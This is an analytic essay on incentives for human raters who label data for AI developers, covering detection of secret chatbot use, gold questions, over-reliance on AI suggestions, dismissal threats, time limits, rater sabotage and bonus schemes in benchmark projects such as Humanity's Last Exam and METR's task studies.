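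Reviewers therefore fall back on timing and on how the comments read. Of the 44 researchers in Velutharambath and colleagues' survey who had noticed AI use, 28 took unusually fast completion as a sign of it. Fast work is a reasonable sign of carelessness but a poor sign of AI use. Skilled raters can also be quick, and the suspected AI users in Xu and Malkin's survey were slower than everyone else, taking a median of about ten minutes compared with six, although this difference could be due to chance.

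Xu and Malkin tested human judgment by having two researchers read the answers without relying on the copying and pasting records. The readers suspected 30 participants, 24 of whom also had suspicious records. They cleared 11 others whose records were suspicious. Nobody knows whether the readers or the records were right where they disagreed, because the researchers had no proof of who had used AI.

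If AI use is rare, most accusations will be false, even from a fairly good reviewer. Suppose a reviewer recognises 70% of AI-made submissions and wrongly suspects 4% of honest ones, roughly in line with these results. The table shows the outcome for 10,000 submissions.

| Share of submissions made with AI | Correct suspicions | False suspicions | Chance that a suspicion is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
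| 1% | 70 | 396 | 15% |
| 10% | 700 | 360 | 66% |
| 30% | 2,100 | 280 | 88% |

Reviewers can detect AI use more reliably by looking at many submissions from the same rater. Sehgal and colleagues recommend combining evidence across studies because a few heavy users account for most AI use. If a vendor acts only after a reviewer has suspected at least five of a rater's 20 submissions, it will act against about one honest rater in 1,000 and 91% of those who delegate half of their work. But this calculation assumes that the reviewer's mistakes are independent. An honest rater who writes in a formal style, or who learned English from textbooks, may look suspicious every time.

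Raters wrongly accused of using AI can lose income. In Velutharambath and colleagues' survey, 39% of the researchers who noticed AI use had rejected submissions, and the same share had blocked workers, often based on signs that Velutharambath and colleagues consider unreliable. Gizmodo has described freelance writers losing jobs because AI detectors wrongly flagged their work. Keeping the grounds for suspicion secret, as the reviewers' instructions require, makes the signs harder to evade, but an innocent rater can't answer an accusation without knowing its basis. The vendor could give the accused rater a few new comparisons under supervision and check whether the quality is similar.

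Preventing AI use can also lower the quality of the work. When Xu and Malkin disabled copying and pasting on Mechanical Turk, 29% of participants gave answers that were irrelevant or as short as "yes". In Veselovsky and colleagues' second study, people told not to use AI left out more essential terms from their summaries, even among summaries that the detector classified as human-written.

### Whether AI-made labels are worthless

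A developer that pays $100 for 60 human judgments and receives a chatbot's instead seems to have wasted its money. People who call such labels worthless usually make four assumptions, each partly true: the AI judges worse than a careful rater, its mistakes recur across the raters who use it, the developer could have run the AI itself, and the rater added nothing.

AI makes mistakes that a careful rater would avoid. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind AI Labels* (Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez, 2026) tested nine language models on labeling online comments from five collections, each with its own definition of terms such as "toxic". The models did better when their understanding of the term was close to the collection's definition. When a model got a comment wrong, improved instructions corrected the label only 35% of the time. The models were also just as confident when given an unsuitable definition.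 A rater who carefully applies a developer's rulebook can therefore be worth more than a model whose understanding of the terms differs from the developer's.

But some raters are careless. *Are Large Language Models the future crowd workers of Linguistics?* (2025) cites several studies in which AI matched or beat online workers at labelling, though mostly on tasks simpler than expert judgment. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026) compares people and language models at deciding whether "they" refers to one person or several. Its researchers had to throw out the work of 23 of their 41 online workers, which raised the cost of 100 usable examples from $41 to $93. An AI's label may well be better than a careless person's, except in work meant to show what people prefer, because an AI can predict people's preferences but its label doesn't record one.

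The assumption about recurring mistakes has better support. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) compared how two AI models and groups of online workers labeled the themes of conversations about health and vaccination. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the two models scored 0.62 with each other, but only 0.47 and 0.44 with the workers' majority labels. Models from different companies can therefore share labeling tendencies that people don't have.

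Suppose careful raters are right 75% of the time and make their mistakes independently, while an AI is right 80% of the time. The majority of three careful raters is right 84% of the time, and the majority of five is right 90% of the time. If all five submit the AI's label instead, the majority is right only 80% of the time.

Human raters also share mistakes, such as preferring longer answers, so taking the majority of their ratings improves accuracy less than it would if their mistakes were independent. Copying an AI's ratings does little harm on a given kind of question if the AI is right 99% of the time on it.

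Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West argued in 2023 that anyone who wants an AI's answers can get them more cheaply by asking the AI directly. AI developers already do this. As Casanova and colleagues note, they use language models to judge other models' outputs, and many train on AI-generated labels alongside human ones. This is the strongest reason to think AI-made labels have some value, since laboratories would hardly use them openly if they were worthless. A rater might also have access to a better model than the developer's, or give the model better instructions.

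However, a developer that openly uses AI feedback chooses the model, tests the instructions and knows where each label came from. When raters secretly delegate to AI, the developer mistakes the AI's labels for human evidence. This is most dangerous when the developer uses human labels to check an AI judge. Schroeder and colleagues showed how large the error can be. GPT-4's labels scored 0.47 against those of people who had worked alone but 0.79 against those of people who had seen GPT-4's suggestions, although the model had not improved.

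A rater who delegates the whole task to AI adds nothing, but in most of the AI use that Sehgal and colleagues observed, the rater still contributed. In 40% of the affected submissions, the person sent ChatGPT a single message. In the rest, the messages typically spanned less than a third of the time spent on the study. A developer that discards everything from a rater who once used AI will lose a lot of human work.

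"Worthless" is therefore too strong. Secretly delegated labels are overpriced, and they do real damage when the developer treats them as independent human opinions.

### What AI does to gold questions and bonuses

Before chatbots, a rater who wanted to save time had to accept a high risk of failing a test. Copying an AI's answers can save as much time with much less risk. The next table uses the earlier batch of 60 comparisons, with ten gold questions and a pass mark of eight, where a careful rater passes 98.8% of the time and spends $80 worth of time. It assumes that copying an answer takes a minute, as careless clicking did.

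| AI's accuracy on the gold questions | Chance that a copier passes | Smallest bonus that makes care worthwhile |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5.5% | $86 |
| 80% | 68% | $257 |
| 90% | 93% | about $1,360 |
| 95% | 98.8% | None is large enough |

Once the AI is as accurate as a careful rater, passing the test is no longer evidence of effort. If the AI is more accurate, a bonus for passing rewards raters for copying its answers. Developers prefer clear-cut questions as gold, and an AI is most likely to get those right. Instructed attention checks have the same weakness, since chatbots can follow an instruction to select a particular answer. Gold questions still catch raters who click at random, and the drone survey suggests that some AI users do this on multiple-choice questions.

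A developer could run popular chatbots on its candidate gold questions and keep only those that the chatbots get wrong. Raters who copy a chatbot's answers would then fail, and the questions would test directly whether a rater catches an AI's mistakes. But sometimes a chatbot disagrees with the answer key because the key is wrong. Suppose there are 1,000 candidate questions with two possible answers, the key is wrong on 2% of them, and the AI is wrong on 5%. The AI will disagree with the key on 68 questions, and the key will be wrong on 19 of those. More than a quarter of the selected gold questions would therefore penalise raters for being right. If the AI is wrong only 1% of the time, the share rises to two-thirds.

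Experts can correct the answer key by checking each disagreement, but this gets more expensive as questions that AI gets wrong become rarer and harder. The questions also go out of date, because this year's chatbots may easily answer ones that last year's failed, and raters can switch to a new model the day it comes out.

So far, the calculations have assigned a monetary value only to the rater's time. But the suspected AI users in the drone survey apparently saved no time, and the contractor who wanted "a little boost" did not mention speed. If people use AI mainly to avoid the strain of concentrating, timing their work will miss much of the problem.

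### Permitted help and over-reliance

A developer could instead let raters use AI and ask them to correct its mistakes. The danger is that people will stop looking for mistakes when they seldom find any. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua modeled this idea and tested it on professional recruiters.

In the model, a person can accept the AI's advice without effort or check it by working out the right answer, which takes some effort. Suppose a rater will make that effort only if it raises the chance of a right answer by more than 20 percentage points. If the AI is right 75% of the time, checking adds 25 points, so the rater checks and is always right. If the AI is right 85% of the time, checking adds only 15 points, so the rater accepts the advice and is right 85% of the time. The better AI has led to worse answers. In Dell'Acqua's full version, the AI's advice is clearer in some cases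 than in others, and people check only the unclear ones. The accuracy of their answers falls as the AI improves from useless to fairly good, then rises again as it approaches perfection.

The same reasoning shows what it would cost to keep raters checking. If checking takes $1.33 worth of time per comparison and always finds the right answer, the extra pay for a right answer must be at least

$1.33 ÷ chance that the AI is wrong.

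That is $5.33 when the AI is right 75% of the time, $27 at 95% and $133 at 99%.

Dell'Acqua hired 181 recruiters at their usual hourly rates, which averaged about $40, and added a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. Each recruiter decided whom to interview from 44 job applications, based only on mathematical ability. The applications described real people who had taken an international test of adult skills, so the right answers were known. Dell'Acqua randomly assigned each recruiter either no AI or one of three AIs, and told those with an AI how accurate it was. The recruiters practised on the first 12 applications with feedback, and the results come from the other 32. The figures below add each AI's estimated effect to the average without AI.

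| AI | Followed the AI | Applications judged correctly | Time per application |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 72% | 20 seconds |
| Right about 75% of the time | 53% | 75% | 30 seconds |
| Right about 85% of the time | 74% | 74% | 19 seconds |
| Almost always right | 85% | 85% | 19 seconds |

Recruiters with the weaker AI spent about 50% more time on each application, which fits the theory. But the gap between 75% and 74% correct could easily be chance. The weaker AI had a clearer advantage on a ten-point measure that also counted recruiters' confidence in each decision, but that result was only borderline statistically significant. Dell'Acqua's other measure of effort, the number of times recruiters clicked to reveal more information, hardly differed between the groups.

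Recruiters with the better AI spent about as long on each application as those without AI, so the results also don't show that it made them put in less effort. The surprising behaviour is the extra work by recruiters with the weaker AI. Those with the better AI would have been right about 85% of the time if they had accepted every recommendation, so by that standard they relied on it too little. The experiment has a reputation for showing a stronger effect. *Human-AI collaboration* (Collins, 2024) quotes Ethan Mollick's popular book *Co-Intelligence*, which says that recruiters with high-quality AI make worse decisions than those with no AI. In Dell'Acqua's results, they did slightly better, by a margin too small to be certain of.

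Reliance was much heavier in Schroeder and colleagues' experiment, where the task was closer to rating. They hired 410 people on Prolific to decide which themes appeared in excerpts from community conversations, with five people labelling each excerpt. Some worked alone, while others saw labels GPT-4 had suggested. Without suggestions, a majority of the five chose 40% of the labels GPT-4 would have proposed. With suggestions, this rose to between 81% and 87%, depending on how the screen presented them.

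People with GPT-4's suggestions felt more confident but took longer, averaging 66 to 79 seconds per excerpt compared with 54 without suggestions, partly because they also had to answer a question about how helpful the suggestions were. The researchers had mixed in test questions on which nearly everyone agrees, and people failed these about as often with AI help as without it. A developer that tracked only speed and test questions would have missed that the labels had changed substantially. For example, people who worked alone found one theme, making decisions based on data, in 4 of the 200 excerpts, while people who saw suggestions as plain text found it in 19.

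The experiment can't show whether the labels got worse, because the task had no answer key. GPT-4 may have pointed out themes that people had overlooked. The experiment also used online workers with no special knowledge of the subject, and experts might overrule an AI more readily. In Dell'Acqua's study, the more experienced recruiters did better than the others when using the weakest AI but worse when using the nearly perfect one, because they were more inclined to trust themselves.

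Developers can keep the benefit of AI help by delaying it until raters have made their own judgment. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a project to label texts in several languages by what they reveal about the writer, used this order. The AI still caught things people had missed, such as an Italian speaker's remark that a dish did not look vegetarian, which suggested that the speaker was vegetarian. The developer also gets an independent label and an assisted label from each person, and can measure how often the AI changes people's minds and whether their labels improve.

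Having raters judge each item before they see the AI's answer saves no time, since they do the whole task without help. It also gives them a new reason to hurry, because they can enter a quick guess and correct it when the AI's answer appears on the next screen. A developer that wants a careful first judgment would have to base some of the pay on it.

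## Job security, time limits and motivation

Even without bonuses, a vendor can punish careless work by dismissing the rater. The threat of dismissal deters carelessness only if the job is worth keeping and likely to last. In accounts from 2025 and 2026, raters describe many jobs that don't meet one or both of these conditions.

### When the threat of dismissal works

Shapiro and Stiglitz (1984) set out the standard argument in *Equilibrium Unemployment as a Worker Discipline Device*, written to explain why wages don't fall until everyone who wants a job has one. In their model, an employer catches careless workers some of the time and fires them. Workers who could immediately get an equally good job would lose nothing by being fired, so they would not take care. Each firm therefore pays an efficiency wage, which is higher than the wage it needs to attract workers. When every firm does this,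 no job pays better than another, but firms hire fewer people, so a fired worker faces unemployment.

Workers in the model take care if

weekly pay ≥ value of a week without the job + cost of care + cost of care × (interest rate + chance that the job ends anyway) ÷ chance of being caught.

The last term is the premium that makes the job worth keeping. It rises with the chance that the job will end anyway, because a worker who expects to leave soon "might as well cheat on the firm".

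Suppose a rater works 40 hours a week at $25 an hour and could earn $20 an hour elsewhere, so the job is worth an extra $200 a week. Rating a batch of 60 comparisons carelessly saves $80 worth of time, as before, and adds 10 percentage points to the chance of dismissal. With ten weeks of work left, dismissal would cost the rater $2,000, so a careless batch has an expected cost of $200, which is more than the $80 saved. With one week left, the expected cost falls to $20, and the rater gains by being careless.

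| Weeks of work left | Expected loss from one careless batch | Weekly advantage over the next best job that would make care pay |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | $200 | $80 |
| 4 | $80 | $200 |
| 2 | $40 | $400 |
| 1 | $20 | $800 |

A rater who knows when the project ends has reason to be careless for most of the last month. The vendor can counter this by offering further work to raters in good standing. If dismissal also meant losing a 30% chance of another ten-week project on the same terms, careful work would be just worth the effort even in the final week.

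How strongly the threat of being dropped motivates a rater depends on their other options as well as their pay. Malone (2026), in *AI companies are paying white-collar experts to train LLMs*, reports that platforms recruit professionals at $100 an hour or more. A lawyer who could earn the same elsewhere would lose little if dropped, while a badly paid rater with no other income may have far more to lose.

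### How long rating jobs last

The Communications Workers of America, Alphabet Workers Union (2025) and the advocacy group TechEquity produced the largest recent survey of American data workers. They shared the questionnaire on social media and through worker networks between April and July 2025, then interviewed 15 of the 160 respondents. People with grievances were probably more likely to answer, and the organisers campaign for better conditions. The respondents also included content moderators and others who don't rate AI outputs. The survey's percentages are therefore poor estimates for raters in general. The report includes no response from the employers.

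Respondents had spent a median of one year with their current employer, which seems long enough for the threat of losing the job to motivate them. But a survey like this is more likely to reach people whose jobs lasted, since someone whose project ended after two weeks may have left this kind of work.

The article about Katya, the former journalist who wrote prompts and ideal answers for Mercor, describes shorter jobs. Josh Dzieza wrote the English original for The Verge, according to Longreads. He interviewed more than 30 workers, most of them under pseudonyms because they feared retaliation. Such interviews can show that something happens but not how often.

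Mercor paused Katya's first project two days after she started and cancelled it a few days later. Another project, which paid about 5,000 people $21 an hour to tag videos for Meta, ended in early November although managers had said it would run to the end of the year. Mercor then invited thousands of them to do the same work for $16 an hour. A Mercor spokesperson told Dzieza that the work is project-based contracting that can be extended, paused or ended at any time, and that many complaints came from people who expected a full-time job.

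This insecurity may come from how laboratories buy data rather than from any plan by vendors to control raters. According to Dzieza, a laboratory typically buys a batch of data, waits to see how it affects the model, and then orders something slightly different or stops. A senior employee of one data company said that vendors often get little notice themselves. Whatever the cause, a rater who has seen projects end suddenly has reason to expect the remaining work to last days rather than months.

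Unpaid time also makes a job less worth keeping. In the union survey, 66% of respondents spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and 26% spent more than eight. Only 30% said they were paid for this time. Someone with the survey's median of 29 paid hours at $15 an hour who also waits eight hours unpaid earns $11.76 an hour overall. More than half of respondents received no pay for the tests that qualify them for work, and 26% received none for training. However, having completed unpaid training can also give raters a reason to keep a job, since they would have to repeat it elsewhere if they were dismissed.

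Even so, many raters are afraid of losing these jobs. Katya applied for dozens of projects and got three, and 86% of the survey's respondents worried about meeting their financial obligations. In Shapiro and Stiglitz's terms, the scarcity of other jobs motivates raters as high wages otherwise would. But raters who fear losing their jobs focus on whatever the employer measures, which may be speed. One respondent recalled a manager of Google rating projects telling raters they would lose their jobs if they didn't work faster.

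Shapiro and Stiglitz considered other forms of discipline that might make up for short jobs. A worker could post a bond, a sum the employer keeps if it catches the worker being careless. But the employer can profit from a false accusation, and outsiders can seldom tell who is right. Something similar can happen when a platform suspends a rater whose earnings it still holds. A worker told the union's researchers about a colleague who had nearly $1,000 in his account and got it back two years later.

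Reputation could also motivate careful work if raters could carry their record to the next employer, but confidentiality agreements make this difficult. Raters often don't know the client's name, and Dzieza reports that they are allowed to describe their work only in general terms. A résumé may therefore not show whether a rater was careful.

### Scores that raters don't understand

How well the threat works also depends on how much more likely careless raters are to lose their jobs than careful ones. Only 14% of the survey's respondents said their employer had stated clearly what they had to achieve to stay in good standing, while 50% found the requirements somewhat unclear and 36% very unclear. Employers had suspended 31% of respondents at some point, most of them without pay. One former worker for the platform Outlier lost access for three months for violating unspecified guidelines and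 got it back only after messaging a friendly manager.

Mistaken dismissals weaken the incentive for careful work even if careless raters remain 10 percentage points more likely to be dismissed. Suppose a careful rater faces a 5% chance of dismissal after every batch. However long the project lasts, this rater can expect at most about 20 more batches, which is two and a half weeks of work at eight batches a week. The job's future advantage is then worth at most $500, so a careless batch has an expected cost of at most $50 but saves $80, and careful work doesn't pay.

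Vagueness can sometimes help, because a rater who doesn't know the pass mark may aim well above it, as some of Ho and colleagues' proofreaders may have done. But this works only if the rater believes that care improves their chances. A worker with a PhD told the union's researchers that people were "randomly let go" whether they had done well or badly, and anyone who believes this has no reason to expect that extra care will protect their job.

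A vendor that keeps its checks secret to hinder scammers could still tell raters what standard applies and which submission fell short. The standard itself can be impossible to meet. One rater at the vendor GlobalLogic said she had to be 97% accurate, judged against guidelines that did not cover many of the AI responses she had to rate.

### Monitoring software

Monitoring can offset the weaker incentive of a short job by raising the chance that careless raters are caught. If carelessness added 20 percentage points to the chance of dismissal instead of 10, a rater would need only two weeks of work left, instead of four, for care to be worthwhile. Mercor requires contractors to install time-tracking software. According to The Lowdown Blog's *The Newest Gig Economy* (2026), the company says the software confirms that contractors are working during billable hours and are not using AI to critique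 AI, which a spokeswoman said some had done.

Time-tracking software can't measure care, and raters can make its record of their time unreliable. Dzieza describes Chris, a television producer whose software tracked his work to the second and prompted him to confirm he was working if he stopped typing for a few minutes. It could also lead to deductions for "unproductive" time. He began switching it off while he read instructions, and kept working without pay when he exceeded the target. A retail expert, by contrast, switched hers off to get help from chatbots.

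Both sets of records are misleading, since Chris's understate the care he took and the retail expert's hide a shortcut. If a vendor used records like these to estimate how long a task takes, it would set the next target too short because they leave out unpaid work. Some workers reject the monitoring itself. Contractors who write help pages for Google through Accenture won a union contract that bans software that tracks keystrokes and mouse movements.

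### Do time limits cause carelessness?

In the union survey, 69% of respondents had to meet average estimated times, the employer's targets for how long a type of task should take. More than half of them said the targets were often too short for accurate work. Workers also described harsher rules. A rater at the vendor Telus said that if a video took ten minutes to check and the estimate was five, he would be paid for five. On some Outlier projects, a task that ran past its maximum time expired and paid nothing.

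Each rule changes how much a rater earns for careful work. At $14 an hour, the Telus rater would earn $1.17 for the video, which comes to $7 an hour if he checks it properly and $14 if he stops after five minutes. This works like a piece rate, although the employer calls it hourly pay. Expiry puts even more pressure on the last few minutes. A rater still reading after 59 minutes of a one-hour task can submit a guess and get paid, or finish reading and lose the whole hour's pay.

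Given these incentives, tight time limits plausibly cause careless work, and some testimony supports this. The retail expert turned to chatbots after her target fell from eight hours per task to five and then to three and a half. Andrew Lauzon, a rater at GlobalLogic, said managers told raters to ask Google's Gemini instead of doing their own research, so that they could finish in five minutes. The raters in Lauzon's case were hardly careless, since their employer had told them to take the shortcut.

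But the survey did not measure anyone's accuracy, and short time limits tend to come with other problems. A vendor that underbid for a contract may cut time, training and pay together. Most respondents said they regularly received tasks for which they lacked adequate training, and one estimated that poor instructions caused 75% of unusable work. Carelessness could also lead to short limits, if managers cut the time allowed after seeing careless raters finish quickly. And people who dislike a job may be more likely both to call its limits unfair and to rush.

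Raters can also skip a task or pass it on instead of rushing. More than 60% of those surveyed did so at least occasionally because the time was too short, and 33% did so frequently every week. This could make the data worse even if no rater became less careful. If careful raters skip the long items and careless ones guess, a disproportionate share of the labels on those items will come from careless raters.

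An experiment could separate these explanations. The vendor would randomly assign raters different time limits on the same items, keep instructions and hourly pay the same, and forbid skipping. Some items would be gold questions whose decisive fact comes near the end of a long response. If short limits cause raters to stop reading, errors should increase mainly on those questions and hardly at all on questions with short responses. If the limits merely accompany bad management, the groups should do equally well. The vendor would need about 1,100 answers in each group to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a fall in accuracy from 80% to 75%, and somewhat more because answers from the same person tend to be similar. A project with thousands of raters could collect them in a day.

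Even a clear result wouldn't show whether raters had become less willing to try or lacked the time to do the work. Offering half of each group a bonus for accuracy would help distinguish these explanations, because a bonus can persuade raters to read faster or concentrate harder but can't enable them to watch a three-hour video in five minutes.

### Work that seems worth doing

Raters also take care for reasons unrelated to pay or dismissal. In 2011, Rogstadius, Kostakos and colleagues had people on Mechanical Turk look for malaria parasites in images of blood, and varied both the pay and whether the work was for a charity or a company (*An Assessment of Intrinsic and Extrinsic Motivation on Task Performance*). People did better work for the charity, and pay did not undermine this effect, unlike in the experiments where small payments backfired.

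Chandler and Kapelner got a different result in *Breaking Monotony with Meaning* (2013). They hired about 2,500 people on Mechanical Turk to mark cells in medical images. They told some that they were marking tumour cells to help researchers, told others nothing about the purpose, and told the rest that their work would be thrown away. Compared with people who were told nothing, those who knew the purpose were more likely to take the job and did more work, but were not significantly more accurate. Those who expected their work to be thrown away did as much work as people who were told nothing, but the quality was lower.

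The experiments suggest that work can suffer when it seems pointless, but it is less certain that a good purpose improves it. Both experiments used short tasks with right answers. Many raters work in conditions close to those of Chandler and Kapelner's middle group, because vendors use code names to hide the client and the use of the data. One worker in the union's interviews had labelled satellite images and wondered what they were for. People who have seen several projects cancelled may also suspect that nobody will use their labels.

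Telling raters more will not necessarily help, since some dislike the purpose of the work. In the union survey, 52% believed they were training AI to replace other people's jobs, and 36% believed they were training it to replace their own. The contractor who told Cox about choosing answers at random or picking the worst said they had felt guilty at the start about doing this kind of work, and that they chose those answers to sabotage the models. They doubted the sabotage made much difference, because hundreds of other people rated the same prompts. This is one anonymous account, so it can't show how many raters do the same.

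Deliberately picking the worst answer takes as much reading as picking the best, so unlike carelessness, it saves the rater no time. It also does more damage. If careful raters choose the better of two responses 75% of the time and a tenth of the workforce clicks at random, the better response gets 72.5% of the votes. If that tenth instead tries as hard to choose the worse response as careful raters try to choose the better one, the better response gets 70%, so each saboteur does twice the harm of a random clicker.

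Constant sabotage is easy to catch because the rater fails nearly every gold question, but occasional sabotage is harder to detect. A rater who normally gets 95% of gold questions right, but deliberately reverses one label in ten, still has about an 85% chance of getting at least eight out of ten right. Higher pay and longer contracts would give this rater more to lose, but someone who objects to the work may accept that risk.

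## Judgments that take hours and are costly to check

Most checks and contracts for raters depend on many quick labels, because luck averages out over dozens of them. A rater who needs three hours to decide whether a financial analysis or a legal memo is sound produces only a handful of judgments a week. The developer therefore has less evidence about each rater, and each piece costs more.

### What a check costs

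Suppose a rater completes five three-hour tasks a week, and an expert who costs $100 an hour checks them by redoing them. Each check costs $300, so checking all five costs $1,500 a week. If the rater spent the same 15 hours on five-minute comparisons, they would produce 180 labels, and the expert could redo ten of them in 50 minutes for $83. Redoing ten of the long tasks would cost $3,000, and the rater would need two weeks to produce them.

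Checking fewer tasks saves the expert's time but requires a larger bonus. Suppose the rater's time is worth $50 an hour, and an AI can help them produce a passable answer in half an hour, saving $125 worth of their time. Careful work passes the expert's check 80% of the time, because experts sometimes disagree with sound judgments, and the shortcut passes 40% of the time. The rater earns a bonus for each check they pass but doesn't know which tasks the expert will pick.

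| Share of tasks checked | Expert's cost per week | Weeks to reach ten checks | Smallest bonus per passed check |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in five | $300 | 10 | $1,563 |
| Two in five | $600 | 5 | $781 |
| All | $1,500 | 2 | $313 |

Bonuses average $250 per task in every row, so in theory the developer should check rarely and pay a large bonus for each check passed. Raters may dislike this, since with one check a week a careful rater would earn no bonus in one week out of five. The average bonus is more than the $150 that three hours of the rater's time is worth, because the shortcut passes so often.

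Gold questions take less expert time per test, since the developer can give the same one to many raters. If an expert settles the answer to a three-hour task for $300 and 30 raters take it, each test costs $10 of the expert's time. But each rater also spends three hours, worth $150, on a question whose answer the developer already knows. For a rater who completes five such tasks a week, one weekly gold task takes up a fifth of their output. This rater would have to do nothing else for 20 weeks to answer 100 gold questions, the number that would expose someone who guesses on a tenth of short items.

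Careful experts also disagree more often about long work. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenAI's test of AI models on tasks from 44 occupations, such as drafting legal documents and building spreadsheets. Experts in each occupation compared finished work without being told who or what had produced it. Two experts who judged the same piece agreed 71% of the time, with half an agreement counted when one called a tie and the other had a clear preference.

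If careful experts agree 71% of the time, it takes about 56 repeated gradings to tell a careful grader from one who flips a coin, with a 5% risk of error in each direction. If the careless grader flips a coin on only half of the comparisons, it takes about 220. A first grading took an average of 109 minutes, which Patwardhan and colleagues value at $86 using median wages, so the checks would cost about $4,800 in the first case and $19,000 in the second. Some of the GDPval graders may have been careless, in which case careful experts agree more than 71% of the time and fewer checks would be enough.

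More effort may not improve a long judgment. Someone who has read a contract twice may be no closer to knowing how a court would interpret it. Bonuses help only on tasks where more effort improves accuracy, and it is expensive to find out whether a long task is one of them. To have a four-in-five chance of detecting a rise in accuracy from 70% to 80%, a developer would need about 290 judgments with the bonus and 290 without it. At $150 each, the raters' base pay would be $87,000. If an expert had to redo every task to establish the right answers, that would add $174,000.

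### Strong pay for what is easy to measure

A developer that can't check the verdict may reward something it can see, such as the written reasons. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) is the standard economic analysis of this choice. It starts from the dispute over paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while critics expected them to drop curiosity, creative thinking and good writing in favour of the basic skills on the test. One teacher in South Carolina gave students the answers.

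In the model, a worker divides their attention between several tasks, and the burden depends only on the total. An hour of reading sources is as tiring as an hour of writing. The employer observes an imperfect measure of each task and pays a rate for each measure. The contract should then maximise

value of the work − burden on the worker − ½ × dislike of risk × variance of pay.

An employer can't pay for reading that nothing measures. Extra pay for the writing then encourages more work overall but also draws attention away from the reading. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that the harder it is to measure one task, the weaker the incentives should be for every other task that competes with it for the worker's time. A flat wage can be the best contract even when one task has a good objective measure and workers respond strongly to pay. This result assumes that workers will do a reasonable amount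 of work without extra pay, so it suits conscientious professionals better than spammers.

Suppose a rater has three hours to decide whether a market report is sound, for a flat fee of $150. They spend two hours reading the report's sources and one hour explaining their verdict, and they catch a serious error 80% of the time. The developer then adds a rubric under which the rater earns $20 for each extra half-hour's worth of detailed reasons. The rater moves an hour from reading to writing, earns $40 more and catches the error only 55% of the time. The developer may still conclude that the rubric is working, because the explanations look more thorough.

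Chatbots make this rubric worse still, because a rater can have one write the long reasons. Capping the length, or paying a flat fee for adequate reasons, removes the incentive to write at length but doesn't give raters any more incentive to read what they are judging.

Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest changing the job as well as the pay, by grouping tasks that are easy to measure into one job with strong incentives and the rest into another with weak ones. For example, one rater could earn a bonus for finding the passage that supports each figure in the market report, which an expert can verify quickly. Another could judge whether the report's argument holds, for a flat fee. Their theory also supports limiting other uses of a worker's time when the work is hard to measure, which is one argument for monitoring raters on flat pay.

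### What real projects have paid for

Several projects have paid people for long or difficult AI-related work, mostly to build tests of AI models. These people wrote questions, answered them or graded finished work, so only some were raters, and their pay rewarded different things.

*QuALITY* (2021) paid for questions that were difficult but still had a clear answer. The project hired 22 writers, most with degrees or professional experience in literature or teaching, to write questions about long passages. For each passage, a writer produced ten questions with four possible answers each. Two validation tasks tested the questions. Writers received detailed feedback from the results and a bonus based on how many of their questions met the project's standard for hard ones. They earned an average of $21.05 an hour. The project measured both difficulty and clarity, so a writer couldn't earn the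 bonus simply by being obscure.

Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions created by Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety to test AI models, paid mainly for difficulty. Scale AI lists $500,000 in prizes, with $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500, plus the chance to be a co-author. Contributors tried more than 70,000 questions on leading AI models. About 13,000 went on to human review, and 3,000 made it into the released exam.

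Every model can get a question wrong because it is hard or because its official answer is wrong. Suppose 5% of the 70,000 trial questions had a wrong official answer, and the models always failed them. All 3,500 would reach the reviewers and make up 27% of the 13,000 questions they received. The contest would have turned a modest error rate into a serious one even if no contributor had been careless, and the reviewers would have had to catch the errors.

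Reviewers for *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) did not have to verify a solution if doing so would take more than five minutes. In the team's later audits, experts disagreed with 15.4% of the answers, and with about 18% in a subset focused on biology, chemistry and health. The rate for that subset rises to 25% if one dissenting expert is enough to count an answer as disputed.

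FutureHouse, which builds AI systems that search the scientific literature, got a higher figure. It compared the biology and chemistry answers with published research and judged about 29% of them incorrect or misleading, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. FutureHouse used AI analysis as well as human reviewers, and "misleading" covers more than "wrong", so its figure and the organisers' are not far apart.

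The multitask theory would predict this result, since the prizes rewarded what the models could measure and almost nothing rewarded a correct answer. But the questions were also at the edge of human knowledge, where experts make mistakes and disagree regardless of pay. Prizes that depended on passing an audit might have reduced errors greatly or only slightly.

Projects that already know the answers can pay people for accuracy. *Language agents achieve superhuman synthesis of scientific knowledge* (2024) describes LitQA, a quiz that requires people to find facts in research papers. Experts who scored at least 80% got a bonus equal to the base payment for each correct answer. Those scoring between 60% and 80% got half of that, and those below 60% got $1 per correct answer. Some also earned $150 for finishing.

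These steps produce large jumps in pay. On a quiz of 20 questions, going from 15 right answers to 16 raises the bonus from 7.5 times the base payment to 16 times. Somebody who expects to finish near 80% has a strong reason to check one more paper, while somebody well below 60% has little reason to try. Websites had also copied some of the quiz questions, and a simple Google search brought up the answers. The bonus rewarded people who found answers this way as much as people who read the papers.

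METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, pays professionals to attempt long software tasks so that it can compare how long the tasks take people with how hard they are for AI. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), these professionals earn $50 to $100 an hour, plus bonuses of $25 to $150 an hour. One bonus is for succeeding and grows with the time spent, so long tasks are worth finishing. Another goes to the person who completes a task fastest.

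In one collection of 189 tasks, 61% of attempts succeeded, and 110 tasks had at least one success. The longest tasks were the hardest to measure. In a recent release, METR put 31 tasks at eight hours or more, but it based only five of those lengths on human attempts and estimated the rest. METR also says its bonuses push recorded times towards the shortest that people can manage.

METR can reward speed because it can check whether the software task succeeded. The same bonus for judging a legal memo would reward raters who stopped reading early. METR also records participants' screens and audio to prevent cheating. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) used 286 successful attempts out of about 460, excluding failures and attempts with problems such as the use of forbidden AI tools. Some participants used these tools despite strong pay, recording and a clear test of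 success.

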